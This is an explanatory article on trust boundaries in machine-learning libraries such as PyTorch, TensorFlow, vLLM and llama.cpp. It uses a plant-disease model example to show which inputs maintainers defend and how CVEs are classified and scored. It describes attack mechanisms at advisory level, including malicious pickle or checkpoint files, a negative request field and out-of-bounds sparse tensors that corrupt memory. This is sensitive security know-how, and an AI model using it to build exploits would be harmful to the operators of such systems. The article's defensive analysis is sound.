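# Trust Boundaries in Machine-Learning Libraries: What the Library Must Defend and What the User Must

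## What a machine-learning library takes in, and from whom

A machine-learning library is reusable code that developers use to build, train and run models. PyTorch and TensorFlow are the best-known libraries for neural networks, and Keras is a simpler interface closely tied to TensorFlow. scikit-learn covers more traditional statistical methods, XGBoost builds models from decision trees, and llama.cpp runs language models that others have trained. A model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the computation that uses them to turn an input into a prediction.

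A running library reads data from many people, including the developer who wrote the program and strangers, a few of whom may want to take over the machine. Each library's maintainers promise that it can cope with some of this data, whatever it contains, and leave the rest to users. To see who supplies what, suppose a university group trains a model that recognises plant diseases in photographs, and a small company later builds a website around it for farmers.

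### From the training run to the public website

The group's programmer starts with a Python script that calls the library's functions, and picks the arguments for each call, such as the size of a layer or the path of a folder. An absurd value may crash the script, but the crash harms nobody else. The photographs are harder to trust, because the group may have gathered them from the web. PyTorch's *Security Policy* classes a model that draws on data from unknown sources as untrusted, just like a model from an unknown developer.

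Large training jobs run on many computers that send each other work over a network. PyTorch's tools for this check no credentials and encrypt nothing. The machines accept connections from anywhere and carry out whatever work arrives. TensorFlow's maintainers warn that their server does the same, and both projects intend these features for internal networks only. Anyone who can reach such a machine can run any program with the permissions of the attacked process, which is called *arbitrary code execution*. XGBoost's workers may also exchange Python objects in pickle, Python's built-in storage format, which can make the program loading it call functions. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* asks users to make sure that no outsider can tamper with that traffic.

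When training ends, the programmer saves a checkpoint, a file that holds the learned numbers and sometimes the code that uses them. An *artefact* is a file or set of files that a user chooses to load. Here the artefact is the weights file and a small configuration file that records the model's structure. The group controls every byte of both files.

The group then uploads the artefact to a hub, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face runs the largest one, where *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. Besides the weights, a repository can hold a descriptive page, configuration files and sometimes Python code that a library can download and run while it loads the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) considers two routes for an attacker,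 who can publish a model on a hub under the guise of a legitimate project or send the file privately, for instance by email. The paper also compares five hubs and finds that only Hugging Face documents active scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub fetches a repository from GitHub instead of storing the models itself, and runs the loading code it finds there.

The number of hostile uploads is hard to estimate. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures from the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. They also cite three months of monitoring on the same hub that found 91 malicious models. Protect AI's count surely includes many false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) report that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Malicious models are probably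 a tiny share of those on the hub.

At the company, a developer downloads the plant model and loads it. Loading involves *deserialization*, which means rebuilding program objects in memory from a stored file or message. For example, the library reads the configuration file and builds a layer for each entry in it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) states, "Model artifacts are not passive inputs." The library looks up the components that the file names and assembles them, so whoever wrote the file has some influence over which code runs. That influence can continue after loading, when the model makes predictions. The attacker has no prior access to the developer's machine, and the attacker's bytes get in because the developer chooses to load the file.

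Once the website opens, farmers start uploading photographs, and anyone else can too. Each upload crosses a *trust boundary* when it reaches the library's image decoder, because data from an untrusted person is passing to code that must behave correctly whatever the data contains. The programmer's own function calls crossed no such boundary. TensorFlow's maintainers consider eight formats, including PNG images and WAV audio, safe to accept from strangers because of the security history of the code that reads them. They want users to isolate the processing of all other formats, and give the example of a malicious video that exploits a bug in the video-handling code to take over the process.

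If the company puts its model on a server shared with other firms, those firms become another source of input. Each can supply models, and so can run code inside the shared service. TensorFlow's maintainers leave it to the operator to isolate the firms from one another.

### What an attacker can gain, and how to contain it

Arbitrary code execution is the worst outcome, since the attacker can then read the company's files, steal its passwords or move on to other machines. Some file formats allow it by design. An attacker can also sometimes achieve it through *memory corruption*, which means reading or writing outside the memory that a program set aside. GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records a flaw of this kind that Ji'an Zhou found in PyTorch. A malicious checkpoint could declare one number of elements and contain another, and a program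 that relies on the declared number can access memory that does not belong to the data. Often the result is only a crash, but a skilled attacker may be able to use the flaw to run code.

*Denial of service* is making a program crash or stall so that others cannot use it. On a shared server, one customer's model might use up all the memory and stop predictions for every customer. Maintainers often decline to treat this as a security flaw. TensorFlow's maintainers argue that models can use up a machine's resources in many ways, and that operators already have remedies, such as rate limits and monitors that restart a broken server.

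The standard precaution is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The company's developer could first try the plant model in a virtual machine that holds no passwords and has no network connection, so that an attack hidden in the file would reach only that empty machine. PyTorch's maintainers advise users to prefer a sandbox for untrusted models, and llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises always using one.

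### Records, scores and policies

A reported flaw may get a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The record has a number, a description and usually the affected versions, and its editors can mark it as disputed if a party denies that the flaw is a vulnerability. A typical example is *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), as listed in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. It describes a flaw in PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 that let a malicious model file run code even when the user had turned on the loading mode meant to prevent this. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

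Most records also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Whoever scores the flaw answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, needs an account, or depends on a user doing something first. A formula turns the answers into a number, which is only as reliable as they are. CVE-2025-32434 has a score of 9.3, based on the assumption that no user needs to do anything. The flaw that Zhou found affects the same loading mode and also begins when somebody loads a bad file, but OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) shows a score of 8.8, based on the assumption that a user must take part. The two scores come from different versions of the formula, so the gap between them means little. The disagreement over whether opening a stranger's model counts as a user's action matters more.

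A security policy is a project's published statement of what it counts as a vulnerability and how to report one, usually in a file named SECURITY.md. The volunteer team that maintains llama.cpp accepts reports only about listed parts of the code. For the server program, it excludes the web interface, experimental features and any bug that only allows denial of service. A report must include a working demonstration, and the team asks for at least 90 days to prepare a fix. The policy also gives advice on untrusted models, inputs and networks, but the maintainers say they consider none of these topics to be vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. PyTorch's maintainers attach the same condition to their own advice. A policy thus separates *defended inputs*, which the maintainers promise the library will handle safely even when an attacker chose them, from inputs that are the user's responsibility.

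### Two ways to sort model files

Of all the things in the plant model's story, the artefact causes the most argument, and much depends on its format. Two distinctions matter.

Some model files contain only weights, so the developer has to supply the code that defines the model. Others contain a complete model, which the library can restore with one call.

The other distinction is between data-based and code-based storage. A data-based format describes the model in a fixed scheme of numbers and text, such as JSON. A code-based format stores instructions for rebuilding the program's own objects, and pickle is the usual example. Digregorio and colleagues sorted the formats of five libraries by both distinctions. Qin and colleagues also distinguish data from code, and they classify two newer formats as data-based: safetensors, which holds weights, and GGUF. The llama.cpp project introduced GGUF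 in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*.

| | Data-based storage | Code-based storage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights only** | Keras weights file (HDF5); TensorFlow checkpoint; safetensors | PyTorch weights file (pickle, loaded with `weights_only=True`) |
| **Complete model** | Keras `.keras` archive; TensorFlow SavedModel; scikit-learn through skops or ONNX; XGBoost JSON or UBJSON; GGUF | PyTorch whole model (pickle); scikit-learn through pickle, joblib or cloudpickle; XGBoost memory snapshot (pickle) |

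PyTorch stores even bare weights with pickle and relies on a restricted way of reading the file to keep code out. Keras belongs in both columns. A `.keras` archive is a ZIP file containing a JSON description of the model, but the model's author can embed compiled Python code in a Lambda layer. The older HDF5 files for complete models can also carry such code.

XGBoost and GGUF files count as complete for a different reason: the library already contains the computation. Every XGBoost model is a set of decision trees, so the file needs only the trees and a few settings. XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO* explains that the JSON file leaves out functions the user has written, and that a user who wants to save them must use pickle. Similarly, ggml's GGUF specification says that the file holds the weights, the vocabulary and the name of the architecture, and that the program opening it must have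 its own implementation of that architecture. A GGUF file may also include a chat template, written in the template language Jinja, that specifies how to format a conversation for the model.

Code-based storage is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 9.3% relied on pickle, including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

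Formats toward the left of the table can also be dangerous. A TensorFlow SavedModel contains only data, but the data describe a program, and the operations available to it are powerful enough that TensorFlow's maintainers tell users to treat loading an untrusted SavedModel as running arbitrary code. XGBoost's developers warn that loading a JSON model from any source other than XGBoost itself may cause crashes and undefined behaviour. The scikit-learn guide *Model persistence* gives its top security rating to ONNX, a format that reduces a model to a graph of predefined operations, but still recommends a sandbox because an ONNX file can represent arbitrary computations.

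A file that contains only weights needs separate code to define the model, and a developer who copies that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights is little safer. Even a harmless-looking value can create a risk. TensorFlow's maintainers describe a program that builds a file path from text in a checkpoint, which lets whoever wrote the checkpoint choose which file the program opens.

Many maintainers have concluded that a model is best thought of as a program. PyTorch's and TensorFlow's policies both describe models this way, and the documentation for Apache Spark, a project that makes software for processing data on clusters of machines, applies the same principle to scikit-learn and other modern machine-learning systems. On this view, the company that loaded the plant model installed a stranger's software, whether or not its developer thought of it as software.

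Suppose one of TensorFlow's arithmetic routines can write past the end of its memory. TensorFlow's maintainers may recognise this as a vulnerability in TensorFlow if an ordinary input, such as a farmer's photograph, can trigger the fault in a non-malicious model and an attacker can exploit it. If only a specially built model can trigger it, they will not, because the user was running untrusted code and should have sandboxed it. The faulty line is the same in both cases, and the damage may be too.

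## A test for whether a bug crosses a defended boundary

Maintainers who judge a faulty line by the way an attacker reached it are asking, in effect, five questions:

1. Who chose the harmful input?
2. By what route did it reach the faulty code?
3. Do the maintainers promise that the library will handle that input on that route?
4. Does the attacker gain anything they did not already have?
5. Did the user switch off a protection or ignore a stated limit?

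A bug is a vulnerability in the library if an untrusted person chose the input, the input arrived by a route the maintainers defend, the attacker gains something new, and the user followed the instructions. If any of these conditions fails, the bug is usually an ordinary defect, which may still deserve a fix.

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which issues CVE records for software in the Erlang family of languages, uses a similar checklist. Its reviewers ask, among other things, whether an attacker can reach the flaw in a realistic installation and whether it affects users who follow documented practice. They treat a crash on invalid input as an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, unless someone can cause it from across a trust boundary.

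### Who chose the input, and how it arrived

TensorFlow's maintainers ask people who report a flaw to explain who can exploit it and what the attacker gains. Reporters must also describe an attack that violates the assumptions in TensorFlow's security policy. If a model can trigger memory corruption, the maintainers want to see an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. This excludes flaws that appear only in a model the reporter built to trigger them.

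Many reports fail at this first step. Raymond Chen, a Windows developer at Microsoft, collects examples in a series of blog posts. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010), he describes a report about a Windows function that expects a pointer to a valid object. If a program passed it a pointer to carefully chosen invalid data, the function could run an attacker's code. But the reporter's sample program supplied that data itself, and whoever writes a program already controls what code it runs. Microsoft's security team still needed five days to close the case. TensorFlow's maintainers later faced the same problem on a larger scale, when they received a large number of crash reports.

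The reporter had found no real application that passed a stranger's data to the function. Chen argues that even if one existed, the fault would lie with the application. Windows also has a function that deletes files, and nobody blames that function when a careless program passes it a file name chosen by a stranger.

That argument does not excuse every function. A delete function is meant to delete the file it is given, but no developer wants an image decoder to overwrite memory. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which bind the organisations that issue CVE records, offer a way to divide the blame. If there is a secure way to use some functionality, each program that uses it insecurely gets its own record. If there is no secure way, a single record covers them all. The test is therefore whether the developer could have avoided the problem by following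 the documentation.

### What the maintainers promise

TensorFlow's maintainers count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a scenario their policy describes as safe. They exclude flaws that matter only in a discouraged use, such as running an untrusted model.

Microsoft follows the same principle for Windows. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. The document names ten such boundaries, such as the one between two users of the same computer. When staff receive a report, they ask whether the flaw violates the goal of a boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to need an update. By default, they treat something as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one.

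A library can also promise that a particular setting is safe. A researcher reported that PyTorch's restricted loading mode could still run an attacker's code. OSV's copy of the report begins by citing PyTorch's documentation, which presented that mode as safe. Without that promise, the finding would only have shown again that untrusted models are dangerous.

### What the attacker gains

A flaw that lets attackers do only what they can already do is not a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* gives the example of a weakness that lets an administrator change the permissions on any file. This does not count because administrators can already do that, but it would count if an ordinary user could exploit it. Chen (2026) responds to a report that an attacker could turn off Windows security features by editing certain settings. Only an administrator can edit those settings,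 so Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

The same argument is common in machine learning. Loading a pickle file can already run its author's code, so a memory error in the code that reads the file usually gives an attacker nothing new. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, is a less obvious case. When it spreads its work over a cluster of machines using a system called Ray, it copies most of the main process's environment variables to the other machines. These named settings often include passwords and access tokens. In vLLM's *Security*, the maintainers argue that restricting the copying would not create a meaningful boundary by itself, because anyone with access to a Ray cluster can already run code on its machines.

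But this argument works only if the intruder's existing access already includes whatever the flaw adds. vLLM's maintainers acknowledge that some operators deliberately keep their passwords on the main server and trust the other machines less. For those operators, copying passwords to the worker machines can give an intruder on a worker a password that was previously out of reach. Showing that the intruder could already run code is therefore not enough, because the test is whether they could already reach the particular files, passwords and machines that the flaw opens up.

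A bug can also let an attacker stop a service. Microsoft counts a weakness as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker make a server fail, but not if it only lets them swamp the server with legitimate requests while the operator still controls the machine. The maintainers of TensorFlow and llama.cpp are less willing to count crashes, so careful projects can disagree on this.

### What the user changed

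Users who remove a protection take on the risk it covered. The CVE Program advises against issuing a record for an authorised user's change to default settings if the effects are well documented or commonly understood. By default, vLLM refuses to decode an image of more than about 179 million pixels, but an operator can disable this limit by setting it to zero. If a stranger's enormous image then exhausts the server's memory, the operator is responsible.

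Defaults get stricter treatment because the user never chose them. The CVE Program advises treating a default setting as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or causes surprising, poorly documented behaviour. It exempts defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. How well known a warning must be is a matter of judgement, and many disputes about written warnings start with that question.

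Software sometimes breaks a limit that the user has respected. vLLM's maintainers told operators to keep one interface on a private network and provided an option for setting its address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes how a PyTorch default undermined that restriction, so that the interface could be reachable from elsewhere. An operator who had followed the instructions was still exposed, and the flaw counted as a vulnerability.

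### One faulty line, three routes

Suppose the library behind the plant-disease website has an operation that resizes images. For certain dimensions, the operation reserves too little memory for the result and writes past the end of that memory. A skilled attacker can use this bug to run code. Suppose also that the library's policy, like TensorFlow's, puts PNG images on the safe list and treats untrusted models as untrusted code.

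The harmful dimensions could come from a picture a stranger uploads, an odd argument in the developer's own script, or a model the developer downloaded.

| | Stranger's picture | Developer's argument | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the harmful input?** | A visitor to the website | The developer | The model's author |
| **By what route did it arrive?** | The upload form, then the company's ordinary model | A function call in the script | A file that the developer chose to load |
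| **Do the maintainers promise to handle it?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Does the attacker gain anything?** | Yes, control of the process that runs the model | No, since there is no attacker | Nothing that the model could not do anyway |
| **Did the user drop a protection or ignore a limit?** | No | Perhaps a documented size limit | Yes, if the developer skipped the sandbox |
| **Verdict on the library** | Vulnerability | Bug | Bug |

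The visitor started with permission to submit a photograph and ended up running programs on the company's server. The company used a benign model and an approved format, so it had no reason to expect this. All the conditions hold, so the maintainers should treat the report as urgent.

In the developer's script, the same write harms only the person who caused it. Vulnerability catalogues contain entries of this type. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) covers a crash in one of PyTorch 2.6.0's pooling functions, which condense the data inside a network. The entry has a medium severity score of 5.5, although, according to its own text, the attacker must already have local access and the vulnerability's existence is in doubt.

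The answer would change if the page let visitors type in a thumbnail size and the company's code passed the number straight to the resizing function, because a stranger would then choose the argument. If the documentation gives a maximum size, the company should have checked the number, and the flaw is in its website. If the write happens at a size that the documentation allows, the company had no secure way to use the function, and the flaw is in the library. vLLM's maintainers have closed a similar route by making their server reject requests that carry their own settings for processing pictures, audio or video, unless the operator starts the server with an option meant only for trusted clients.

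The resizing bug in the downloaded model case does not cross a defended boundary, even though a stranger is attacking the developer, because the format already lets the model's author read or write files through legitimate operations. Fixing the bug would not remove that ability. The verdict could be different for a format that holds only numbers, or for a loading mode that the maintainers promise will reject code, because the memory error might then be the author's only way to take control.

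### When customers can upload models

Now suppose the company lets farming businesses upload their own models and runs them all on one server. A customer uploads a model that triggers the faulty write.

TensorFlow's maintainers leave isolation to the operator and do not treat a lack of it as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. vLLM's maintainers also provide no isolation between customers who share a server process, and they recommend running a separate copy of vLLM for each customer who needs isolation.

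The company's customers could previously only request predictions, but now one can read another's data, which is a vulnerability in the company's service. Fixing the resizing operation would not remove it, because a hostile customer could get the same result through other operations in the model. Whether an attacker gains anything therefore depends on whose boundary we examine. The customer gains access to other customers' data in the service, but the library gives them nothing beyond what any model's author can already do.

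The remedy is to put each customer's model in its own sandbox. A customer who runs code there has only the access the company meant to give, and a flaw that lets the customer escape is the sandbox maker's responsibility. The company should also check what isolation the sandbox maker promises. Microsoft, for example, does not intend ordinary Windows Server containers, which share the host's kernel, to isolate hostile customers from each other. It recommends Hyper-V isolated containers for that and defends the boundary around them.

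### Bug, vulnerability and severity

The company's developer, the library's maintainers and the editor of a vulnerability catalogue might all call the faulty write serious and mean different things. Whether it is a bug depends only on the code, and the resizing operation is wrong on every route. One repair would fix it on all of them. Whether the bug is also a vulnerability in the library depends on the five questions. If it is, its severity depends on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm that would do.

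Maintainers can fix a bug even if they don't consider it a vulnerability. In a 2013 post in the same series, Chen responds to a report that a file with a certain name, placed in a certain Windows folder, could force a restart. Chen thanked the reporter and said Microsoft would fix the problem, but did not accept it as a vulnerability because only administrators could write to that folder. Microsoft normally delivers such fixes in a later version of the product instead of a security update, so the classification mostly affects how soon users get them.

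For severity, vLLM's *Security Policy* sets out four levels. Its maintainers also take past issues, common default settings and typical uses into account.

| Level | Typical flaw | Usual CVSS score | How the maintainers prepare the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | A remote attacker can run code or take over the system without an account or any action by a user | 9.0 or higher | In private |
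| **High** | The harm is serious, but the attack needs special conditions or some trusted access, such as access to a cluster's network | 7.0–8.9 | In private |
| **Moderate** | An attacker can crash or disrupt the service, but cannot run code or steal data | 4.0–6.9 | In public |
| **Low** | The flaw leaks minor information, or needs local or highly privileged access and does negligible harm | Below 4.0 | In public |

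By these criteria, the stranger's picture is a critical problem if it lets the attacker run code and a moderate one if it can only crash the server. The maintainers coordinate with selected organisations before telling the public about critical and high-severity flaws. They develop fixes for other flaws in the open, where anyone can read about the flaw before installing the fix.

A flaw's general type is a poor guide to its severity. vLLM's maintainers list side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing, as examples of low severity. One such flaw let an attacker infer from response times whether another user's prompt began with the same words, and OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025) does rate it low. Another timing flaw affected vLLM's check of API keys, which programs use as passwords. The check took longer the more characters were correct, so an attacker could work out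 a key piece by piece. GCVE gives that flaw a high score of 7.5. A stolen key lets the attacker past the server's own authentication, which is more serious than revealing a single prompt.

Scoring a library is harder than scoring a finished product, because nobody knows how every developer will use it. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which maintains the scoring system, advises analysts to assume a reasonable worst case and to state that assumption. Its example is close to the resizing bug. An image-conversion library might well be used in a program that accepts images from strangers over a network and passes them on unchecked, so the analyst should assume a network attack. Each product that contains the library then needs its own assessment. A program that opens only local files is scored for a local attack, and a program that never calls the faulty function scores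 0. The plant company could therefore be right to ignore the resizing bug, even if it has a high score, if its website never resizes images.

A score can also make a plain bug look like a vulnerability. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-201* (2025) describes a PyTorch function that gave incorrect output for certain out-of-range arguments. The entry has a score of 5.3, which is for an attacker who works over a network, needs no account and can partly disrupt a service. The description mentions neither an attacker nor a disruption. Wrong output could matter in some applications, but to call the bug a vulnerability, someone would have to show how an outsider could supply the argument and benefit from the result.

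### Where the test gives no clear answer

Some policies do not cover the input in question. The seven-line policy in PyTorch 1.13.1 covered how to report a vulnerability but not which inputs the library would withstand. The policy in PyTorch 2.6.0 is far more detailed but does not address absurd function arguments.

Microsoft would infer from such silence that no promise exists. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow somebody to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", which leaves room for unwritten promises. The function's purpose is probably the best guide. Developers use a PNG decoder to open other people's pictures, so maintainers who publish one without a warning implicitly invite them to do so. Publishing a low-level routine that takes a matrix size as an argument implies no such invitation. Many functions fall between these extremes, and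 reasonable people will disagree about them until the maintainers document their policy.

A second difficulty is that maintainers write their own list of promises, so they could dismiss any flaw by declaring it out of scope. For example, llama.cpp's policy accepts reports about the code that reads GGUF model files but excludes problems with untrusted models. A maintainer could cite that exclusion to dismiss a report that a malicious GGUF file can corrupt memory, even though the policy covers the code that reads the file.

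Asking what an attacker gains from a bug is a check that does not depend on the maintainers' wording. Maintainers who exclude pickle files can point out that the format already allows a file to run code when it is loaded. A file that should contain only numbers and text does not allow this, so an attacker might gain control solely because of the bug. Volunteers may still have good reasons to exclude such bugs from their work, above all a lack of time, but the danger to users remains.

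The CVE Program also limits maintainers' power to decide whether a flaw in their own software counts as a vulnerability. A supervising organisation must decide for itself if the flaw is already public and the organisation with the first right to issue a record declines, has announced in advance that it will decline, or does not reply within 72 hours. If an organisation cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, the rules advise it to issue a record, though they do not oblige the maintainers to fix anything.

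The test also assumes that one person chose the harmful input, but often several people contribute to it. When a farmer's photograph passes through the plant model, the numbers that reach the resizing operation depend on both the photograph and the model. TensorFlow's requirement that the model be benign suggests checking whether one person's contribution can cause the harm when the other's is honest. The photographer is the attacker if a photograph can trigger the write in an ordinary model, and the model's author is the attacker if the write requires a specially built model.

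This works less well when a language model writes code. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a sandboxed container. The model's developers shaped what it writes, the operator enabled the tool, and a visitor supplied the prompt. vLLM's maintainers warn that a hostile prompt can influence the code, and that by default the container may be able to reach the operator's internal network. The same prompt may produce harmless code one time and harmful code the next, so nobody can reliably say how much of the result the visitor chose. The cautious course is to treat the code as the visitor's own and give it no more access than the operator would give the visitor.

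## Function arguments and end users' data

Even after the plant company has a model it trusts, the library receives two kinds of values with each website request. The developer writes some of them, such as the size to which every photograph is scaled, into the program, where a stranger cannot change them. A farmer, or any stranger using the website, can freely choose the rest, including the photograph and perhaps a number typed into a form.

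The library cannot distinguish values the developer wrote from data an end user supplied. When the program calls a resizing function with the number 800, the function receives the same number whether the developer wrote it in the script or an end user just typed it.

Maintainers can either make every function withstand every possible argument, which takes work and slows each call a little, or tell developers to check end users' data before passing it to the library. TensorFlow's maintainers started close to the first approach and have since moved most of the way to the second.

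### TensorFlow's 400 records

An operation is a single step in a model's computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Under their older policy, TensorFlow's maintainers counted any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or exit uncleanly as a vulnerability. They also counted a matrix multiplication that let somebody run arbitrary code, but they did not fault an operation designed to write files for writing one.

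This rule gave researchers a lot to test, because TensorFlow has a great many operations and most of them take several arguments. A program called a fuzzer can feed them malformed values automatically. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* has roughly 400 entries, most of them from 2021 and 2022.

Many of the entries are nearly identical except for the operation's name. One operation crashes when it receives an empty input, another when it receives a list instead of a single number. Often the crash comes from a CHECK, a line of code in which TensorFlow's programmers state a condition they expect to always be true. If the condition is false, the program stops immediately. Stopping is safer than continuing with bad data, but it is an unclean exit, so it counted.

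The number of entries fell to 21 in 2023. Thirteen are plain crashes caused by null pointers, impossible arithmetic or failed checks. Five are more dangerous because they involve reading or writing memory out of bounds.

Most entries describe the bad argument but not how a stranger could supply it. Two from 2023 come closer to explaining this. For one, the reporters built a single-layer model that worked normally on expected inputs, then crashed it with an input that had a dimension of zero. Anyone allowed to send data to such a model could crash it.

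The other is an overflow that a 346-frame Full HD screen recording can cause. Each frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,220,800 numbers. The 346 frames therefore contain 2,152,396,800, just past 2³¹ (2,147,483,648), where a signed 32-bit counter overflows. At 30 frames a second, that is under twelve seconds of recording, so a user could trigger the bug by accident.

### The narrower rule

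TensorFlow's maintainers now recognise memory corruption in an operation as a vulnerability only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". They have removed the old sentence about unclean exits. Most of the 400 records would probably fail the new test, because they show a bad call in a script but not how an outsider could reach it.

The change makes sense because the person who picks an operation's arguments is usually the person who writes the model, and gains nothing new from a memory error. The old rule also created a lot of work. In 2022 the maintainers typically promised to include each fix in the next version and two or three older ones, even when the bug was a crash that no outsider could trigger. Companies that scan their software for known flaws got an alert for each record, and hundreds of alerts about harmless crashes can make it easy to miss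 the one that matters.

The maintainers apply the same reasoning to eager mode, TensorFlow's default mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Eager mode skips some checks on the shape of an operation's arguments. The maintainers consider the risk low because an attacker would need to control the model, and they also advise against serving models in this mode.

But a developer who builds a web service may call single operations directly, in eager mode because it is the default, and pass them numbers from a visitor's request. The visitor then controls an argument without controlling any model. Skipped checks matter in practice. One of the 2022 records covers a crash that the maintainers had already dealt with once and that reappeared in eager mode.

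The standard of proof can be criticized too. The maintainers do not define "production-grade", and they require an exploit that works against a model Alphabet has published, but a company's own benign model can use an operation that none of Alphabet's models use. Memory errors can also harm people when nobody has written an exploit. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes an integer overflow in one of vLLM's low-level routines. Under certain conditions, the overflow put part or all of one user's answer into the response to another user in the same batch.

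TensorFlow's maintainers are right to ask how a stranger could reach the fault, since the answer distinguishes the screen recording from the hundreds of test scripts. But requiring a working exploit seems excessive. A reporter who shows that ordinary data makes a plausible model write outside its memory has shown a danger to users. Turning that write into control of the machine may take weeks of skilled work, but an attacker may be willing to do it.

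TensorFlow's operations do not protect against unsafe arguments, so developers must check any number, shape or list from an end user in their own code before passing it to an operation.

### PyTorch's records of 2025

PyTorch later went through a smaller version of the same thing. The security company Corgea lists 32 CVE numbers for it, 24 of them from 2025. A few are serious, such as the flaw in the restricted loading mode. Many others each concern a single function that crashes or corrupts memory when someone who already has access to the machine calls it with bad values.

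Their severity labels are inconsistent. GitLab's copies label four of the local memory errors "critical", but Corgea gives each a score of 5.3, which is medium. These four errors are in functions that pack sequences, compile models or run one cell of a recurrent network. OSV lists the crash in a pooling function at 5.5, but the score is only 3.3 in OSV's *GHSA-3749-ghw9-m3mg* (2025), a copy of GitHub's entry for the same flaw. The two scores differ only because one treats the crash as a high loss of availability and the other as a low one.

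OSV's *PYSEC-2025-209* (2025) is harder to defend. It covers a crash that occurs when PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, processes a model with a particular pair of conversions. The score is 7.5, on the assumption that an attacker can cause the crash over a network with no account and no help from a user. But someone, normally the developer, must first write and compile that model. A team that sorts its alerts by score would look at this crash before any of the four memory errors.

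### Which formats strangers may send

TensorFlow's maintainers do promise safety for eight file formats: PNG, BMP and GIF images, WAV audio, CSV tables, PROTO (Google's scheme for structured records), and RAW and RAW_PADDED, whose bytes are the numbers themselves. Their safe list excludes everything that the companion package tensorflow-io reads.

The maintainers do not discuss each omission, but differences in the formats' complexity would explain the pattern. A CSV file is comma-separated text, and RAW data needs hardly any interpretation. A video file wraps several compressed streams in a container, and each of the many compression schemes needs its own decoder, which could miscalculate a length.

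JPEG is not on the list either, and it is the usual format for photographs on the web, so TensorFlow's promise would not cover most of the farmers' uploads. The plant company could decode them in a sandboxed process that has no access to anything else and pass only the resulting pixels to TensorFlow. Accepting only PNG would also work, but it might inconvenience farmers who upload from their phones.

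### A negative number in a request

Unlike a library of functions, a server program such as llama.cpp's server or vLLM receives strangers' requests directly, with no developer in between to check them. Its maintainers therefore know that every field in a request came from outside.

One such field in llama.cpp's server was n_discard. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long conversation fills the context, the server can drop some of the older text and move the rest up. n_discard sets how much to drop, and a value of zero leaves the amount to the server.

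Debian's *Bug#1125060*, a notice to the maintainers of its llama.cpp package, reports that the server copied n_discard straight from the request without checking whether it was negative. A negative value had no effect until the context filled up. Then the code that removes old text received a range whose end came before its start, the code that moves the remaining text received a negative offset, and the server wrote outside its memory. An attacker could trigger this every time, and it could crash the process or give the attacker control of it.

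The record, CVE-2026-21869, became public on 7 January 2026, before a fix existed. In April, llama.cpp's maintainers changed the server to set negative values to zero when it reads the request. That is the best place for the check because negative values then can't reach any later code.

OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) lists a score of 8.8, which assumes that the attacker needs no account but that a user must act first. The attacker can send the request directly, so it is hard to see what the user would need to do. If no user action were required, the score would be 9.8.

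This is a vulnerability in the library under the five questions. A stranger chose the value, it came through an ordinary request, and it could give the stranger control of a machine that they could previously only ask for text. The maintainers accept reports about the server's code, although they advise against using the server on an untrusted network.

More faults of this severity have since turned up in llama.cpp. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* reports ten flaws in the program. Two let the server keep using memory after releasing it, and both were still unpatched on 1 June 2026.

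### A check that PyTorch had switched off

The vLLM case involves two projects, and neither had made an obvious mistake.

Before a language model processes text, the server turns each piece of it into an embedding, a row of numbers. vLLM also let clients send embeddings directly, as a PyTorch tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers with a shape, such as 500 rows of 4,096. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only the nonzero values, their positions, and the shape of the full array.

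Corgea's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* reproduces the advisory for CVE-2025-62164. The attack went as follows:

1. A client sent a request containing a sparse tensor in which at least one position lay outside the declared shape.
2. vLLM loaded the tensor with PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which had no reason to object because the tensor contained no code.
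3. PyTorch has a check for impossible positions, but it was off by default, and vLLM had not turned it on.
4. vLLM confirmed that it had received a tensor holding an accepted type of number.
5. vLLM expanded the tensor into a full array. PyTorch reserved memory for the declared shape, then wrote the value at the impossible position, outside that memory.

Anyone with access to the interface could do this and crash the server or possibly take control of it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) gives a score of 8.8 and lists versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1 as affected.

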